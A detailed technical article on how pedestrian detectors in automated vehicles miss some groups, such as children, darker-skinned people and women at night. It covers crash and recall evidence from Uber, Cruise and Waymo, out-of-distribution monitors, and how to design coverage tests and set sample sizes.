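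In natural light, the detector did better on lighter skin in photos that annotators had marked as well lit, but skin tone made little difference in those marked as dimly lit. If darker-skinned people were simply harder to see in the dark, a larger gap in the dimly lit photos would be more likely.

Lighting can distort skin tone labels as well as detection. An annotator may choose a darker category for a person who is standing in shade, and the shade also makes that person harder to detect, whatever their skin colour. FACET's annotators record a range of tones partly for this reason. Camera exposure may also matter, as it may for masks and reflective strips. When the exposure is set for a bright street, people with darker skin may lose the most detail in shadow, and more training images taken the same way might not help.

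To avoid some of these problems, Pathiraja and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator. They filled a virtual town with copies of one pedestrian, drove a car through it on autopilot, and collected about 1,000 images per run. They repeated the runs with different pedestrians and five levels of fog. Skin tone made little difference to detection when the figures were dressed similarly. But almost all the figures had only their face and hands bare, so skin took up a small part of the image, as a mask does. The comparison also used only one figure for each skin tone, so it cannot rule out an effect on other people or in other clothes.

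The evidence does not show that pedestrian detectors generally miss darker-skinned people more often. The evidence is weakest for real streets at night, where a gap would matter most. Results for faces, which are mostly skin, are more consistent. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether face detectors do worse on women or men, but that the detectors tend to do worse on darker-skinned people in all of the studies.

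### Why detectors miss children

The age gap has held up much better. In the early version of Li and colleagues' study, every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults on every dataset, and the difference was significant in 30 of 32 combinations. More accurate detectors also show the gap. In the latest version, Faster R-CNN misses 26% of children and about 5% of adults. The labels cover only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but a gap of 20 points is far too large to be due to chance.

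Size is the most obvious explanation. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. With the Zenseact camera, a one-metre child is about 83 pixels high at 22 metres and 37 at 50 metres, while a 1.7-metre adult is about 62 pixels high at 50 metres. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall, so an audit with that cutoff would include the adult at 50 metres but leave out the child. *Descriptor* (2026), a paper on thermal driving images, calculates that a one-metre child at 50 metres is only 16.5 pixels high with one sensor and 23.3 with another. It gives 50 metres as the minimum detection distance for braking from 100 km/h.

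The simulator results support this explanation. In clear conditions, recall (the share of people found, here averaged over several overlap requirements) differed by up to 9.45 points between figures of different body sizes. Close to the car, DETR's average confidence in its correct detections did not differ by body size, which is what we would expect if the number of pixels were the main problem. In the thickest fog, the largest difference in recall fell to 4.95 points. Performance fell overall, which left less room for a gap, so the smaller difference does not mean that detection improved for children.

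Children are also rare in street images, so having too few of them in the training data remains a possible cause. Li and colleagues tried to address the imbalance by randomly discarding up to 80% of the adults from the test and recalculating the gap, which barely changed. But randomly removing adults from a test should change their miss rate only by chance, and it doesn't affect what the detector learned. The experiment rules out an artefact of the test's proportions but leaves open whether more children in the training data would help.

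Comparing children and adults of the same pixel height would be more informative. Khoshkdahan and colleagues designed a similar check for posture, repeating their comparisons on people at least 110 pixels tall. If the age gap disappeared after such matching, a sharper camera would probably help more than more pictures of distant children. If the gap remained, the cause might be children's proportions, movements or rarity in the training data. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal detector for young pedestrians, notes that vehicles, poles and other people may hide children, and that traditional datasets lack age labels.

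Matching helps find the cause, but it should not replace the original comparison. A child and an adult at the same distance are in the same danger, even if the child's smaller image fully explains why the detector misses only the child.

Even a large gap can fail a significance test when a subgroup is small. Li and colleagues report an average age gap of 21.57 points in rain and 21.28 without it, but three of the four specialised detectors no longer showed a significant gap in rain. They suggest that rain may reduce bias. The loss of significance may instead reflect a small sample, because all the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

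### Women at night

A smaller finding about gender also remains in the latest version. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate at night is 3.37 percentage points higher for women than for men. In the early version, the gap was 3.50 points at night and almost zero by day.

Height alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because women's shorter average height should produce a gap by day as well. Height might matter more in poor light, when a detector has less other information. Women and men in these images may also differ in how dark their clothes are or how close they walk to street lamps. Li and colleagues did not test these possibilities, so their finding shows a difference in performance but does not establish its cause. The simulator runs do not settle the question because they varied fog instead of darkness.

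### Wheelchairs, walking aids and posture

No published audit appears to compare how often detectors miss wheelchair users with how often they miss other pedestrians. Li and colleagues left out disability because it is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. Scoring rules that exclude seated people, like those of EuroCity Persons, may also hide missed wheelchair users.

Some indirect evidence suggests that detectors may miss people in wheelchairs. The detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested seemed to rely most on the outline of the legs, which a wheelchair changes or covers. The same study found a bias against people seen from the side, which is how drivers usually see someone crossing the road. But a wheelchair is also large and distinctive, so a detector could learn to use it as a cue.

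Testing with a single wheelchair would not be enough. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) stresses that wheelchairs vary in appearance. People using walking frames or crutches also have different outlines from wheelchair users. The paper's models identify the type of wheelchair from a photo so that an accessible automated vehicle can prepare for boarding. Good results on that task would not show that a car can detect a wheelchair user in the road.

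### From research detectors to cars

All these audits tested detectors that researchers can download. According to Georgia Tech, critics of the 2019 study objected that it had not examined the models and data that car companies use, which are not public. Jie Zhang, a researcher on the 2023 study, said in a King's College London press release that manufacturers do not disclose their software, but that their systems are "usually built upon the same open-source systems" and so are likely to have the same biases.

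Shared software is a reason to test cars for the same weaknesses, but it does not show that cars have them. A company can take an open-source design and train it on its own images, which may include many more children. Performance also depends on the confidence threshold and the design that the manufacturer chooses. The eight detectors in the latest version miss between about 5% and 44% of adults. A car's cameras also capture a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may have radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

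The age gap is more likely than the skin-tone gap to carry over to deployed systems, because a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance in any camera. But a miss rate of 44% in single images does not mean that cars miss 44% of children. IIHS also uses a child mannequin in its tests, which gives manufacturers a reason to work on the problem. Simulated pedestrians could help isolate the causes, but measuring the gap in a particular car requires access to its installed system. Outsiders rarely get that access, although internal documents became public in the dispute over Cruise's driverless cars and children.

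## How gaps are found once vehicles are on the road

Researchers used track tests of reflective clothing and academic audits of age and skin tone to check for weaknesses they already suspected. Once vehicles are on public roads, crashes, leaked documents, complaints and patterns in a company's own recordings can also reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Software can automatically flag unfamiliar inputs, but it is poorly suited to finding people whom a detector has missed.

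### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a self-driving system that Uber was still developing, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had Uber play back the sensor data and built a timeline from it.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when it was still more than 100 metres away, but its software kept changing its classification of her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the labels and predicted paths:

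| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Vehicle and other, alternating | Staying still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
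| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown | Staying still, partly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. Whenever the object's label changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. It then treated Herzberg as a new object with no history and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Until the last 1.5 seconds, neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

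The software assigned a person on foot no typical goal unless a crosswalk was nearby, and the nearest one was more than 100 metres away. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's more precise final report, the software could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It instead labelled Herzberg a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist at different times.

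The software kept making wrong predictions until the car no longer had time to stop. Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. The test car was nearly 50 metres from Herzberg 2.5 seconds before the impact, but its software had classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

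The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off during the test.

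The car's sensors detected Herzberg and tracked her until the crash, so a miss rate would not include this case. Her appearance may have contributed to the changing labels, since a person pushing a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist. But the labels in the timeline came from radar and lidar, so they are weak evidence of how a camera-based detector would have handled her. The NTSB's findings cover the system's design, the operator and Uber's management of risk, and don't mention training data.

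Earlier incidents had not exposed the problem. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, which would not reveal how the software tracked pedestrians. Uber also regularly reviewed video segments from its cars, but the video alone would not have shown the software changing an object's label. The records of the software's decisions would have shown this on any drive where it happened, even without a crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

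### What the Cruise documents show

In November 2023, outsiders learned about Cruise's difficulties with children when the news site The Intercept reported on internal documents from the General Motors robotaxi company. Later coverage often conflated failing to detect a child with failing to take extra care near one.

To take extra care near children, a car must detect a person, recognise that the person is a child, and drive differently as a result, for example by slowing down in case the child runs into the road. If the detector draws an accurate box around a child and labels it "pedestrian", this does not count as a miss, but the car may still drive too fast.

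The passages that other outlets quoted are mostly about whether the cars take extra care around children. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes one safety assessment: "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children". Cruise also wanted its cars to distinguish children from adults so they could be more cautious near children.

The evidence for missed detections is less direct. According to TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, The Intercept wrote that the cars had "so much trouble recognizing children in certain scenarios that they risked hitting them". Those are the journalists' words, and "recognizing" could mean noticing a child or telling one from an adult. Futurism adds that the cars became worse at identifying children while Cruise was trying to fix the problem, which is ambiguous in the same way.

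In one test, a Cruise car struck a child-sized dummy at 28 mph (45 km/h) even though its software had recognised it, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The detector may have found the dummy too late, since a car at that speed travels more than six metres in half a second. The fault could also have been in predicting the dummy's path or in braking.

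Cruise also ran simulations. TheStreet quotes an assessment that reads, "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". The wording suggests engineers had simulated a real encounter to see what the car would have done without a human driver. Simulations like this can reveal dangerous situations without anyone getting hurt, but their results depend on assumptions about how the child and the car would have moved. The quoted statement also doesn't mean that a collision was likely.

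According to a safety memo reported by The Intercept, Cruise ran fewer driverless cars in the daytime to avoid encountering children, and considered this effective at reducing the overall risk. In the mixture formula from the first section, this corresponds to reducing children's share of the people the cars encountered. It would lower the number of collisions even if the cars performed no better near each child.

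Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet that The Intercept's report was "misrepresenting" the company's practices and operations. In Cruise's favor, Futurism knew of no child whom a Cruise car had hit. Safety teams are also supposed to write down what could go wrong, and phrases such as "may not" and "can't rule out" are normal in that work. Readers saw only the passages that journalists had selected. But Cruise took the risk seriously enough to change when its cars drove. Futurism also quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, who describes a memo as stating that the cars could hit more children than an average rideshare driver would.

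Jalopnik reports that the documents also show Cruise worried about having too little data on how children behave. This shortage would affect predictions of where a child will go next, which is a separate problem from having too few images of children to train a detector. The published quotations show that Cruise knew its cars might not take extra care around children, but not how often its detector missed children or why.

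### From an incident to a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, was already investigating Cruise. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), a letter sent to the company that November, concerns allegations that the cars "may not be exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians". That description covers both failing to detect people and driving carelessly near people the car has detected.

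NHTSA had little evidence at first. Its initial report on Cruise included two videos from Reddit and gave the total number of relevant pedestrian incidents as unknown, according to 404 Media. Evidence was scarce partly because the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by autonomous vehicles, although companies have to report certain crashes to the agency.

A company that finds a safety defect files a recall, and for self-driving cars the remedy is usually a software update. On 19 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles running software from before a 17 September 2026 update. The cars stop for the hand signals of a police officer directing traffic but may not stay stopped, according to NHTSA recall information reported by 界面新闻 (Jiemian News) in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). A car that then enters the intersection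 without permission could cause a collision.

Waymo said that before the collision that led to the recall, one of its cars had followed an officer's directions and something had temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall, so it was disclosing a problem it had already found and believed it had fixed.

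Neither the recall summary nor Waymo's statement describes this as a perception failure. The car had responded correctly to the first signal. It might then have lost track of the officer, or it might have had a poor rule for how long a signal to stop remains valid. These two faults would need different fixes, and adding more images of police officers to the training data might not help with either.

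Waymo was more explicit in its filing on freeway construction zones that July. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the cars' behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Recognition failure is therefore a possible cause, but the filing does not state how much it contributed.

Crash reports can be just as hard to interpret, because they describe what a car did, and finding out why usually requires its internal records. One report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA describes a collision in Austin, Texas, in May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove into the intersection, where it collided with another car. The summary lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no injuries. This sounds much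 like the problem in the later recall, but no link between them has been established.

A recall also doesn't prove that a fix works. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta. The investigation's summary listed that one report and none from the manufacturer. Tanya Topka, who runs the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo about a letter documenting 19 cases in Austin, and whether it planned a software fix and a recall. That December, Waymo filed a recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) for cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again too early. In November 2026, the agency began investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was deployed.

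Construction zones followed a similar pattern. Four months after its construction-zone filing, Waymo issued its second recall of November 2026, this time over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo has stopped driving on freeways while it works on a remedy. If a system missed pedestrians because their appearance had changed, counting its failures after an update would also be better evidence than a company's announcement that it had fixed the problem.

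Incident reports can reveal a detection gap only if it has visible effects. A detector could miss thousands of people in masks on the pavement without causing a collision, a violation or a complaint. Finding those misses requires checking the detector's output from uneventful driving.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data. Many detectors use a network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before it produces a label. Images of people in ordinary clothes tend to produce similar features. If a new object's features are far from the usual ones, it may be something the network has not learned.

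A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) applied to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Engineers first compute the average features of the training examples in a class, such as pedestrians. They then measure how much each feature varies and which features tend to vary together. For a new object with features x, the distance d is given by

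d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the training average and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary individually and together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. If the features vary independently, the formula reduces to

d² = Σ ((feature value − training average) ÷ standard deviation)²

In this second formula, Σ means adding the terms for all the features. The standard deviation measures how far a feature usually lies from its average.

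Suppose a network has only two features, with averages of 10 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A new object with the values 14 and 4 has a distance of 2, because its first feature is two standard deviations from the average and its second is exactly average. Another object with the values 10 and 6 has a distance of 4, because its second feature is four standard deviations from the average. The second object is more unusual, even though it differs from the average by 2 units and the first object differs by 4.

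The full formula also accounts for unusual combinations of features. Suppose the two features usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. An object with both features 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.6. If one feature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other is 1.5 below, the distance is about 4.7, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

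Engineers then choose a threshold. With two normally distributed features, a threshold of 2.45 accepts 95% of ordinary objects, and the other 5% are false alarms. A camera that records 30 frames per second with ten people in each frame produces 300 boxes a second, so the monitor would flag about 15 ordinary boxes every second. A car can't brake or call for help each time, so storing the flagged images for engineers to examine later is more practical.

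In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how well such monitors work with a detector trained on BDD100K, a set of driving images. They ran the detector on everyday photos from COCO and OpenImages that contained none of the object types it had learned, so every box it drew was a mistake that a monitor should flag. They set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar objects and counted how many of the mistaken boxes it also accepted.

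| Monitor | Mistaken boxes accepted, COCO | Mistaken boxes accepted, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence score alone | 81% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58% | 60% |
| VOS | 44% | 36% |

VOS, the researchers' own method, generates artificial features at the edge of each class during training and teaches the network to treat them as unfamiliar. It did considerably better than the other two monitors but still accepted more than a third of the mistaken boxes. Newer monitors may do better. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because its objects belonged to completely different categories from those in the training data, whereas a pedestrian in a mask or a reflective vest still belongs to a category the network was trained on.

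### Why a monitor can overlook a missed person

A monitor that scores the detector's boxes can't score a person the detector missed, because that person has no box. It is more likely to help with mistaken boxes, such as a statue labelled as a person.

A monitor that scores the whole image doesn't need a box, but one person has little influence on the score. In the Zenseact camera's images, a box around an adult 22 metres away covers about 0.1% of the picture. A change in the weather or the buildings would usually affect the score far more than one person's clothes. Some monitors score small regions or individual pixels instead, which could reveal an unfamiliar shape without a box, but they could also raise false alarms in many more places in each image.

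Even when the detector finds a masked person, the distance may look normal, because ordinary variation in hundreds of features can hide a clear change in a few. As an invented example, suppose a network has 1,000 independent, normally distributed features. For ordinary pedestrians, the squared distance averages 1,000, and a threshold of about 1,075 accepts 95% of them. If a mask shifts ten features by two standard deviations each, the average rises only to 1,040. The monitor would flag about 23% of masked people, compared with 5% of others.

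A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also miss people who are hard to detect. Small children and people in black coats at night can be hard to detect even if the training data contains many similar images. The monitor may also flag someone in an unusual costume whom the detector finds easily. A low rate of flagged images is therefore weak evidence that a detector is finding everyone.

### Comparing sensors and frames

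A second sensor can help find people the camera misses. If a car has lidar, software can work out where each object the lidar detects should appear in the camera's image. An upright, person-sized object with no matching camera box is a possible miss, which engineers can check in the image. In Tempe, radar and lidar gave the same woman different labels within half a second. A company could also search its recordings for disagreements like that.

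This comparison can also be used to estimate the detector's miss rate. Suppose lidar finds 900 people whom human reviewers confirm in a set of recordings, and the camera's detector finds 855 of them. The detector missed 45, or 5%. Nobody has to count everyone in the recordings, but the estimate is accurate only if the detector does equally well on people the lidar missed. A distant child covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, so both sensors may miss the same children, which would make the estimate too low.

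Lidar is more likely to help when the camera's problem is darkness or contrast, because lidar provides its own light. It doesn't identify what someone is wearing, so a person or another program still has to label the clothing in the camera image before anyone can compare subgroups. Many cars with PAEB have no lidar, but a manufacturer could fit it to a few test cars with the same camera and detector to look for misses that would affect the whole fleet.

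Software can find some misses from camera recordings alone by comparing successive frames, without anyone drawing new boxes. If a detector finds someone in ten frames, loses them for three and finds them again nearby, it probably missed them in between. But something such as a van may also have briefly hidden the person. Waymo's hand-signal incident involved an obstruction of that kind, and in such cases the car's software needs to keep track of the person while they are out of sight.

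Software can also trace a pedestrian backwards through recordings. If a detector first finds someone at 15 metres, the software can check earlier frames to see whether they were already visible at 30. A simple count would record that person as found, but a late detection leaves less distance for braking. Neither method helps if the detector misses someone in every frame, as it might if their clothing is the cause, so consistent failures may be harder to find than occasional ones.

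### Reviewing footage and counting attributes

Human reviewers can find people whom every sensor and program missed, but only if they look at whole images. Reviewers who see only the detector's boxes will find false alarms but no misses. Reviewers find more problems per hour in flagged images, near misses and sensor disagreements, but these can't be used to estimate the overall miss rate because they aren't a typical sample. A random sample can be used for that, although it will contain few examples of anything rare.

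Checking how well a detector handles a rare appearance takes a lot of footage. If a detector finds all n people in a random sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 1% for people in reflective clothing, the detector would therefore have to find about 300 of them without a miss. If one pedestrian in a thousand wears such clothing, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 pedestrians. Software that searches for reflective clothing could reduce the work, but it must search independently of the detector, or it will leave out the people the detector missed.

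A company can also track how often an attribute appears, without first measuring errors. Reviewers or software might record the share of pedestrians wearing masks each week and compare it with the share in the training and test data. If the share rose suddenly, engineers would know to test the detector on masked people before a crash occurred. They could run a similar test if more children appeared near a new route.

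Counts based on the detector's own boxes will somewhat understate the share of any group the detector misses more often than others. In the invented example from the first section, masked people make up 60% of those on the street but only 52.5% of those the detector finds. The rise from 0.1% would still be obvious, but a smaller rise could disappear if the detector missed nearly everyone with the new appearance. A random sample of whole images would correct this error, but it would not help with an attribute that nobody had decided to count. A company that had left masks off its list in 2019 would have had no earlier figure to compare with the one for 2020.

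## Choosing and counting the appearances a test must cover

Testing a detector before release also starts with a list of attributes. Coverage testing checks that the tests include the variations a system should handle, singly and in combination. Engineers define the conditions in which the system has to work, list the attributes of people and scenes that vary within them, and choose a few values for each. They then count how often each value and combination occurs in the data, collect examples of whatever is missing, and set a pass mark for each subgroup.

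### Writing the list

The list of appearances to test starts from the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, contrasts this with the operational domain, which is the world as it is. In ASAM's proposed format, engineers mark every attribute on an agreed list as inside or outside the design domain. The description can then cover everything on the list, but ASAM accepts that no list can include every attribute.

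Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, give a long list of factors drawn from their work on autonomous vehicle projects. Its four parts cover the operational design domain, the objects and events a car must respond to, the car's own manoeuvres, and fault management. The entries on the design domain include road slope, weather, glare, local driving customs and the age of the map. Those on objects and events include potholes, fallen power lines, funeral processions and low-flying aircraft.

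The list describes people mainly by their behaviour. One entry covers cooperative, uncooperative and malicious people, and those unaware of how the autonomous system operates. Another covers people who may be unable to follow the rules of the road, such as children and people who are injured, disabled or drunk. The list has no entries for clothing, face coverings, skin tone or carried objects. Some of these are covered indirectly, since realistic examples of the listed construction crews and parades would include reflective vests and costumes. But a tester who relied on the list alone could test with both children and adults but dress them all in similar clothes.

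A test list for pedestrian detection needs its own entries on appearance, because a detector depends on how things look as well as how they behave, while behaviour matters most to the software that plans the car's path. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that a description of an intersection written for a camera system must include colour, texture and lighting, which a description written for planning can leave out. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do) gives race, gender, and the type and colour of clothing as examples of pedestrian attributes.

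Each attribute also needs values, and broad values can hide failures. NIST found that face recognition performed differently with white and red masks, a difference that a single "masked" value would have hidden. But each extra value adds combinations to count and test.

### Counting what the data contain

Hawkins (2025) works through the procedure for a road sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, the British standards body. The guide lists six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the overall light level, how much of the sign is hidden, and how damaged it is. The first three have four values each and the others have three. The data are about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign from German roads. A count showed too few images with heavy rain, so the developers in the example added artificial ones.

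The guide calls for images of every viable combination of features, but the shortage it describes concerns a single value, heavy rain. Checking combinations would be much harder. The six features have 1,728 combinations. Spread evenly, 52,000 images would provide about 30 for each combination, and fewer than one for each class of sign within each combination. Some combinations may not be viable, but real images are so unevenly spread that many of the rest would probably have none.

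For pedestrians, rare combinations become scarce just as quickly. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand wears reflective strips and one in ten appears at night. If the two are unrelated, one pedestrian in 10,000 wears strips at night. A dataset of 100,000 different people would contain about ten of them, although it might have a hundred people in strips and so seem to have enough examples.

If a test set lacks examples of an appearance, engineers can search old recordings, film at other times and places, or stage scenes with volunteers. They can also edit or generate images, although these may differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector.

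### Sixteen cases that cover every pair

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so testers often settle for every pair of values. As an example, take six attributes of a pedestrian scene:

- headwear: none, cap or hood
- face covering: none or mask
- clothing: dark, light, reflective strips or costume
- carried object or mobility aid: none, large bag, walking frame or wheelchair
- lighting: day, dusk or night
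- age group: adult or child

There are 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 576 full combinations. The number of pairs of values for any two attributes is the product of their numbers of values. Headwear and face covering give 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, and headwear and clothing give 3 × 4 = 12. Adding the results for all 15 pairs of attributes gives 133 pairs of values.

One test case, meaning one value for each attribute, contains 15 of these pairs. Clothing and carried objects alone form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and a case can contain only one of those, so covering every pair takes at least 16 cases. The following 16 are enough:

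| Case | Clothing | Object or aid | Lighting | Headwear | Face covering | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | None | Day | None | None | Adult |
| 2 | Dark | Large bag | Dusk | Hood | Mask | Child |
| 3 | Dark | Walking frame | Night | None | None | Child |
| 4 | Dark | Wheelchair | Night | Cap | Mask | Adult |
| 5 | Light | None | Dusk | Cap | None | Child |
| 6 | Light | Large bag | Day | None | Mask | Adult |
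| 7 | Light | Walking frame | Night | Hood | None | Adult |
| 8 | Light | Wheelchair | Night | None | Mask | Child |
| 9 | Reflective strips | None | Night | Hood | Mask | Adult |
| 10 | Reflective strips | Large bag | Night | None | None | Child |
| 11 | Reflective strips | Walking frame | Day | Cap | Mask | Child |
| 12 | Reflective strips | Wheelchair | Dusk | None | None | Adult |
| 13 | Costume | None | Night | None | Mask | Child |
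| 14 | Costume | Large bag | Night | Cap | None | Adult |
| 15 | Costume | Walking frame | Dusk | None | Mask | Adult |
| 16 | Costume | Wheelchair | Day | Hood | None | Child |

Four cases could include every value at least once but show reflective strips only by day. They would then omit strips at night, the combination the Honda Accord failed on in AAA's tests. Cases 9 and 10 include that combination. A programme that uses only the standard mannequin's fixed outfit covers just one clothing value, whatever the lighting.

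A test that covers every pair of values can still miss a failure that needs three attributes together. Suppose a detector fails only on wheelchair users in reflective strips at night, perhaps because glare from the strips hides the chair. The table has strips at night in cases 9 and 10, wheelchairs at night in cases 4 and 8, and a wheelchair user in strips in case 12, but case 12 is at dusk, so the detector would pass all 16 cases. The six attributes have 516 combinations of three values. The 16 cases can cover at most 320 of them, and covering them all would take at least 48 cases.

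Real scenes can combine even more factors. Koopman gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights. Each of these is ordinary on its own, and a dataset could contain many examples of each but no image of them together. Koopman and Fratrik call the number of combinations the essential next problem, because a system may handle every factor separately and still fail when some occur together.

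Evidence from conventional software suggests that pairs are a reasonable compromise. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined how many conditions had to coincide to cause known failures. One or two conditions were enough to cause 97% of the failures in a set of medical devices and 93% in a NASA database, but only 70% in a web server. These figures may not apply to neural networks, which respond to thousands of pixels at once. Testers can also add larger combinations that they have reason to suspect will cause failures. Hawkins's guide adds partly hidden signs in fog and low light, after discussions with experts about what is difficult for human drivers and earlier autonomous systems.

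### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark should follow from what the car needs. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then considers how many signs it will meet, how many frames it needs to respond to each one, and how far away it must begin to brake. Hawkins concludes that the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

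An average over frames can still conceal a dangerous pattern. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector could meet the 95% requirement while missing one sign in twenty in every frame where it appears, and the missed signs might all be dirty or partly hidden. A pedestrian detector could similarly miss everyone in one kind of clothing, so each subgroup needs its own pass mark. Abrecht and colleagues also recommend measures that reflect danger, since an error on a nearby pedestrian usually matters more than an error on a distant one.

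The pass mark determines how many people each subgroup must include. If a detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it finds all of n independently chosen people is

chance of no misses = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector misses 1% of people, the chance that it misses none of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 3/n rule for reviewing footage comes from this calculation. If reviewers find no misses among 300 people, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. For a limit of 5%, 59 people without a miss are enough.

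A good detector can fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% would miss somebody in about 26% of such tests. Testers can allow a miss or two if they decide this in advance and use a larger sample. For the same 1% limit at 95% confidence, they need 473 people if they allow one miss and 628 if they allow two.

The total also depends on how specific a claim the company wants to make. Testing 300 people in each of the 16 cases takes 4,800 people, and testing 300 in each of the 576 combinations would take 172,800. If the claim concerns only people in reflective strips as a group, 75 people in each of cases 9 to 12 would be enough, but the 1% limit would then apply only to an equal mix of those four cases. If the detector missed none of the 75 wheelchair users wearing strips at dusk, the company could conclude only that the miss rate for that case is below about 4%.

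### Why frames are not people

These calculations require independent examples, and successive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, 300 frames can come from ten seconds of one person crossing a road. A common approximation for the number of independent examples is

effective number = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per person − 1) × correlation)

Here correlation measures how closely results for the same person agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose 300 frames show ten people for 30 frames each. If the correlation is 0.5, the frames are equivalent to about 19 independent examples, and a test with no misses can only put an upper limit of about 14% on the miss rate. If the correlation is 1, the frames are equivalent to ten examples, and the limit rises to 26%.

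Filming more people is not enough if they are too alike. Three hundred road workers from one company may all wear the same vest, so detecting every one of them would show little about how well the system detects people in other vests. Filming people in the same weather, on the same streets or with the same cameras can also make the results correlated. A good sample therefore varies everything that the subgroup's definition does not specify.

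Test images must also be independent of the training images. Abrecht and colleagues warn that almost identical frames from one video can end up in both sets, which makes the measured performance unreliable. The Cityscapes dataset reduces this risk by assigning all images from a city to a single set. Even a separate test set becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a detector, because their choices begin to fit that set.

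### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 all deal with incomplete data or unforeseen conditions, but they apply to different systems and leave companies to set many of the numbers.

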